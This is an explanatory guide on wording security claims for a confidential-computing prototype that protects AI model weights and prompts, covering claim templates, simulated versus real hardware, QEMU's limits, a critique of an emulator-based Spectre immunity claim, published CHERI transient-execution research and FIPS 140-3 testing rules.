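Software developers are responsible for protecting against side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a paper on tracking which parts of memory an Intel CVM is using. AMD considers the techniques out of scope for SEV-SNP and recommends code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. A developer can follow this advice in its own encryption code, but would also have to check the libraries that process prompts inside the CVM.

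AMD refers customers to the memory or server manufacturer about Rowhammer in a server's main memory, because susceptibility varies with the memory chips and their settings. The company renting the server may not know who made its memory, so it should ask the provider what make and model the memory is, whether ECC is on, and whether anyone has tested that memory against current attacks.

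## Writing claims that a prototype supports

The company's customers will probably never see its test scripts. They will decide whether to use the service based on a sentence such as "the platform protects your prompts with confidential computing." The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) separates what people mean by security from how they know when they have it, and a useful claim has to cover both.

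### A form for claims

| Field | What to write | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Property | One thing that should hold, such as "the host can't read the weights in GPU memory" | "Secure", which could mean several properties |
| Adversary | What the attacker controls and what they can't reach | Leaving it out, so that readers assume the strongest attacker |
| Build tested | The exact products, firmware, drivers and mode | Naming only a product family |
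| Tests run | What the tester did, how many different cases they tried, what counted as a pass, and when | "Extensively tested" |
| Parts simulated | Every part that stands in for hardware | Mentioning the simulator only in an appendix |
| Assumptions left to hardware | What the chips must do that no test has checked | "Assumes a secure platform" |

Put together, the fields make a short paragraph:

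> On [build], [property] held against [adversary] when testers ran [tests] on [date]. The build simulated [parts]. The claim assumes that [hardware assumptions].

Test results are written in the past tense because a test shows only what happened when it was run. A test can support "the GPU rejected 50 replayed transfers", but "the GPU can't accept a replayed transfer" needs a proof or an argument about the mechanism. If the only evidence is the manufacturer's description, the accurate wording is "NVIDIA designed the GPU to reject replayed transfers". An engineer should write "none" or "not tested" rather than omit a field, because readers tend not to notice that a field is missing.

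### The example prototype at three stages

The version numbers and test counts in these claims are hypothetical.

#### All software

The strongest true claim is about the key-release service, since the company will deploy that code:

> In version 1.4 of the prototype, the key-release service refused all 240 requests that contained a reused nonce, an invalid signature or an unapproved hash, and released the key to the approved configuration. The attacker could send the service any message but had no access to the computers running the prototype. Ordinary programs simulated the CVM, GPU and DPU and kept their signing keys in files. The finished system needs hardware to protect those keys and the weights from the host.

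The claim "The prototype keeps the model weights secret from the cloud provider" is false, however many tests the prototype passes, because this build has no barrier against a host adversary.

The company can make a conditional claim about the provider, such as "The design keeps the weights secret from the host if the processor and GPU block the host's access to their protected memory." To support this claim, the company needs an argument that the listed conditions are sufficient, which the 240 refusals don't provide.

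#### A real CVM and GPU with a simulated DPU

> The test server had an AMD EPYC 9005 processor and an H100 in full confidential mode, with the listed firmware and driver versions. A tester who controlled the hypervisor found no plaintext weights or prompts in the CVM's private memory or the staging buffers, and could not read them from the GPU's protected memory. The GPU rejected 50 altered and 50 replayed transfers. An ordinary program simulated the DPU, and a recording of its traffic contained only ciphertext. The claim assumes that the processor and GPU work as their makers describe in cases the tester did not try, that nobody has extracted their keys, and that nobody attaches equipment to the server.

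The claim "Hardware attests every component that handles the company's data" is still false, because the DPU carries the encrypted prompts and its report is signed with a key stored in a file. To make the claim true, the company would need a report from a physical DPU, signed with a key that the DPU's administrator can't copy.

If the users' encryption ends inside the CVM, the company can claim before the DPU arrives that the prompts are secret, given the assumptions above, because their secrecy doesn't depend on the DPU. It can't yet claim that the DPU keeps other customers away from the company's traffic, because the simulated DPU served no other customers.

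#### All hardware

> In all of the listed tests, a tester who controlled the hypervisor and the DPU's software could not read the dummy weights or prompts, or alter them without detection. The tests ran on a server with the listed processor, GPU, DPU and firmware, and no part of the build was simulated. The claim assumes that the provider's server matches the tested one, that the chips also work as described in untested cases, and that the provider does not physically attack the hardware. The provider can still see the size and timing of traffic and can stop the service.

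The claim "the provider cannot obtain the weights" is still false. The company has no evidence of resistance to physical attack, and the provider has the physical access that an attack like TEE.fail requires.

This claim also needs a date. Fabricked affected processors already in use, so a claim that had looked well supported turned out to be wrong, although nobody had changed the servers.

### Four common overstatements

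| Overstatement | What the build did | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Hardware-grade isolation" | Ran the simulated GPU as a separate process | "The simulated GPU runs in its own process. The operating system keeps ordinary users out of its memory, but an administrator can read it." |
| "Attested" | Signed its own report with a key from a file | "The simulated GPU signed a report with a test key, and the service verified the signature." |
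| "Resistant to side channels" | Ran in an emulator without caches or realistic timing | "Nobody has tested side channels, and this emulator can't reproduce them." |
| "Encrypted" | Set a status flag | "The device reported an encrypted link. Nobody has examined the traffic." |

Running the simulator in a virtual machine can make the first overstatement sound more plausible. *Security*, QEMU's security policy, distinguishes virtualisation, in which the physical processor runs the guest's code with hardware support, from pure emulation. Users of pure emulation "must not rely on QEMU to provide guest isolation or any security guarantees". Even in the supported configurations, guest isolation means preventing the guest from attacking the host, whereas a TEE has to protect the guest from the host.

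The policy affects two parts that a TEE prototype is likely to use. QEMU can connect to a simulated device in another process through the vfio-user interface, but the two processes share memory, and under the policy there is no security boundary between them. QEMU also has a virtual IOMMU. QEMU's developers treat a flaw that weakens its isolation between a guest's devices as an ordinary bug if only the guest's kernel or administrator can trigger it. A DMA test that passes on this virtual IOMMU is therefore weak evidence of isolation, even inside the emulator.

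An engineer can check part of this automatically. QEMU's developers mark the machine, accelerator and device types that they consider security boundaries. QEMU accepts unmarked types by default, but rejects them with the option `-compat insecure-input=reject`. If the prototype won't start with this option, it depends on a type that the developers don't consider a security boundary.

The limits of a demonstration belong in the message that people see. Intel's RemoteAttestation sample uses an imitation attestation service, but this is disclosed only in a source code comment. Printing "Simulated attestation succeeded" would have avoided confusion.

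A tester needs to look at the data before a team can describe it as encrypted. The acceptance tests that use a marker and an altered byte do this for a staging buffer. Examining an encrypted PCI Express link requires an interposer or a protocol analyser, so a team without either should state whose claim of encryption it is relying on.

### A claim of immunity drawn from an emulator

A published example of the side-channel overstatement concerns the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. Modern processors predict which way a program will branch and start on the instructions that follow before the prediction is confirmed. After a wrong prediction, the processor discards the results, but the data it touched can stay in the cache, a small, fast memory. Spectre exploits these wrong predictions, and Meltdown exploits instructions that use forbidden data before the processor has acted on a failed permission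 check. In both, the attacker times memory accesses to find out what is in the cache and works out the secret from that.

*Design high-confidence computers using trusted instructional set architecture and emulators* (Wang, 2021) proposes an architecture called TRISA. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 and went online again in June 2025, so a reader could mistake it for new work. TRISA combines the open RISC-V instruction set with CHERI's protected pointers, a separate security chip for keys, a quantum random number generator, and two buses that separate internal traffic from internet traffic. Wang writes that TRISA "could be immune from Spectre and Meltdown".

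#### What Wang tested

Wang writes that TRISA "is being tested" on Ubuntu Linux, and describes building QEMU for RISC-V. Wang also describes a development board with an FPGA programmed for the new instruction set. The paper reports no attempt at either attack, no measurements and no comparison with an unmodified RISC-V processor, but it concludes that the emulation "shows" an improvement in security.

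"Could be immune" reasonably describes a hope about a proposed design, and a short design paper doesn't have to include attacks. Wang also lists plausible countermeasures, such as instructions that stop the processor from executing later code early. The paper's conclusion is harder to defend because it presents the emulation as evidence.

#### What QEMU can show about Spectre and Meltdown

QEMU could show that an operating system starts on the new design, that programs run, and that the processor rejects an out-of-bounds pointer. These results are useful, but they concern what instructions do, while Spectre and Meltdown depend on how a chip carries them out. According to QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting*, the emulator does not attempt to reproduce how long an instruction would take on real hardware, and leaves the rest of the micro-architecture (the chip's internal workings) to slower, more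 detailed tools.

If a Spectre attack on TRISA in QEMU recovers nothing, that is not evidence that TRISA's protections work. QEMU doesn't emulate a branch predictor or cache, so the same attack would also fail on an ordinary emulated RISC-V processor without those protections. If a tester did measure a leak, it would come from the physical processor running QEMU, which does predict branches.

#### CHERI on a processor that runs ahead

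Better evidence exists about one of TRISA's ingredients. Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Speculation for CHERI*, tested a RISC-V processor with CHERI that does run ahead, CHERI-Toooba, on an FPGA. They found a new family of Meltdown attacks, one of which works as follows:

1. The attacker writes the bits of a pointer to the secret as ordinary data. The result has no valid tag, so the processor should not use it.
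2. The attacker arranges for the processor to guess a branch wrongly.
3. On the wrong path, an instruction asks the processor to turn the bits into a valid pointer. The processor should refuse, but it passes the pointer to the next instruction one cycle before it finishes the check.
4. The next instruction reads the secret through the forged pointer. Another then loads an array element whose position depends on the secret.
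5. The processor discards all this work, but the array element stays in the cache, where the attacker can detect it.

The attack read about 1.4 bytes per second without errors. In QEMU, the forged pointer would fail its check before the next instruction ran, so the attack would never reach step 4.

This flaw shows that adding CHERI to a processor doesn't make it immune to transient-execution attacks. It doesn't prove that TRISA is vulnerable, because the flaw was in one processor's design, and Fuchs and colleagues removed it by completing the check before passing on the result. Fuchs (2025), in *Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI*, states that CHERI's designers did not have these attacks in mind.

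The same work supports Wang's broader view that part of the fix belongs in the architecture. Fuchs and colleagues proposed a rule that limits which memory a CHERI processor may access during speculative execution, and the draft CHERI standard for RISC-V adopted their recommended change. Enforcing the whole rule slowed the CHERI-Toooba processor by 3.43% on average.

A more direct way to test TRISA already existed when the TRISA paper first appeared. In *Developing a Test Suite for Transient-Execution Attacks on RISC-V and CHERI-RISC-V*, Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) reproduced all the major transient-execution attacks on a speculative, open-source RISC-V processor. Until someone runs such tests on TRISA, a claim that fits Wang's evidence would be "TRISA combines measures that may reduce Spectre and Meltdown leaks. Tests so far use QEMU, which can't reproduce these attacks."

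#### Authors who state their limits

To find flaws in CHERI-Toooba, Fuchs and colleagues cleared its caches, loaded one permitted word and ran random instruction sequences. They then checked the cache-miss counter. An unexpected miss meant that the processor had accessed forbidden memory. Of 2,000 sequences, 2.55% exposed a violation. After the repairs, the tests no longer found the known flaws. The researchers also inspected the processor's code and found no other sources of violations, but they write that their testing "is not exhaustive" and may have missed some cases. Readers can therefore tell what the researchers tried and how far to rely on the results.

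Schreyer is similarly careful about fault injection in QEMU. She states in her thesis that the emulator's trade-offs "limit the claims made in this study" and warns that results may differ on Arm's version of CHERI. She also defined success separately for each attack. A buffer overflow, for instance, succeeded only if writes beyond the buffer completed without an error.

### What certifiers require of the tested object

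FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt, sign and hold keys. Its rules on simulation depend on what the test is for. NIST's *Table 4*, guidance from the US standards agency, summarises them from a manual dated October 2025:

| Kind of test | Is an emulator or simulator allowed? |
|---|---|
| Operational testing of the module | No. The laboratory must test the actual module through its own ports, interfaces and services |
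| Forcing the module into an error state | Yes, to supplement a review of the source code, if the laboratory explains why it can't force the error in the actual module |
| Checking that an algorithm gives correct results | A module simulator is allowed if the module's interfaces don't give access to the algorithm |

The guidance also sorts the required evidence into about 60 groups and lists the permitted methods for each. It allows a simulator for 13 groups and an emulator for 10.

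For operational testing, the laboratory may use a test harness or modify the module to cause an error, but nobody may change the code or circuitry responsible for the response under test. By this standard, a tester of the example prototype could alter a message on its way to the key-release service, but could not patch the service's nonce check and count the result as evidence about the product. Removing that check is still a good way to find out whether the test detects its absence.

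The company's own staff can run the tests in a controlled laboratory if laboratory staff watch the inputs and responses. A reviewer of the prototype could similarly choose which byte to change while an engineer runs the script.

FIPS 140-3 also limits when a result for one hardware module can be applied to another. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources*, a manufacturer can list several hardware modules on one certificate only under certain conditions, which depend on how the modules differ. NIST provides a table of regression tests for these cases. An engineer who wants to extend a result from an H100 to a B200 should likewise list the differences between the two and rerun any tests those differences could affect. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, also ties a certificate to a defined product version and configuration, called the target of evaluation.

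A certificate for a GPU's encryption module would not show that the GPU's memory firewall works, because the firewall is a different mechanism. The company should name the certified module and its version rather than call the server "FIPS certified".

### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Property.** Does the claim name a specific property? Ask the author to replace "secure", "trusted" and "protected" with what should happen.
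2. **Adversary.** Who is the attacker, and do they control the machine that runs the protection? If they do, look for the hardware that stops them.
3. **Build.** Could another team assemble the same system from the listed products, versions and settings? Check whether any part was in debug mode.
4. **Simulated parts.** Is every part real, simulated or absent, and does the claim depend on one that isn't real?
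5. **Status messages.** Which code produces the word "attested", "encrypted" or "secure"? Find out whether it can ever report failure.
6. **Keys.** Where is each signing and encryption key, and who could copy it?
7. **Tests.** How many different cases did the tester try, and what counted as a pass? Repeating one case on a deterministic program adds nothing.
8. **Controls.** Did the attack succeed with the protection off? If it failed both times, the test is not evidence for the protection.
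9. **Changes for testing.** Did anyone modify the code that produces the response under test?
10. **Scope.** Does the claim cover a product, version or attack that nobody tested?
11. **Sources.** Which statements come from the company's tests, which from independent researchers and which only from the manufacturer?
12. **Assumptions.** What must the hardware do that nobody has checked, and has a published attack already broken any of these assumptions?
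13. **Date.** When did the tests take place, and which updates or new attacks would require repeating them?
14. **Wording.** Can you rewrite the claim in the six-field form without guessing? Return it to the author if you can't.
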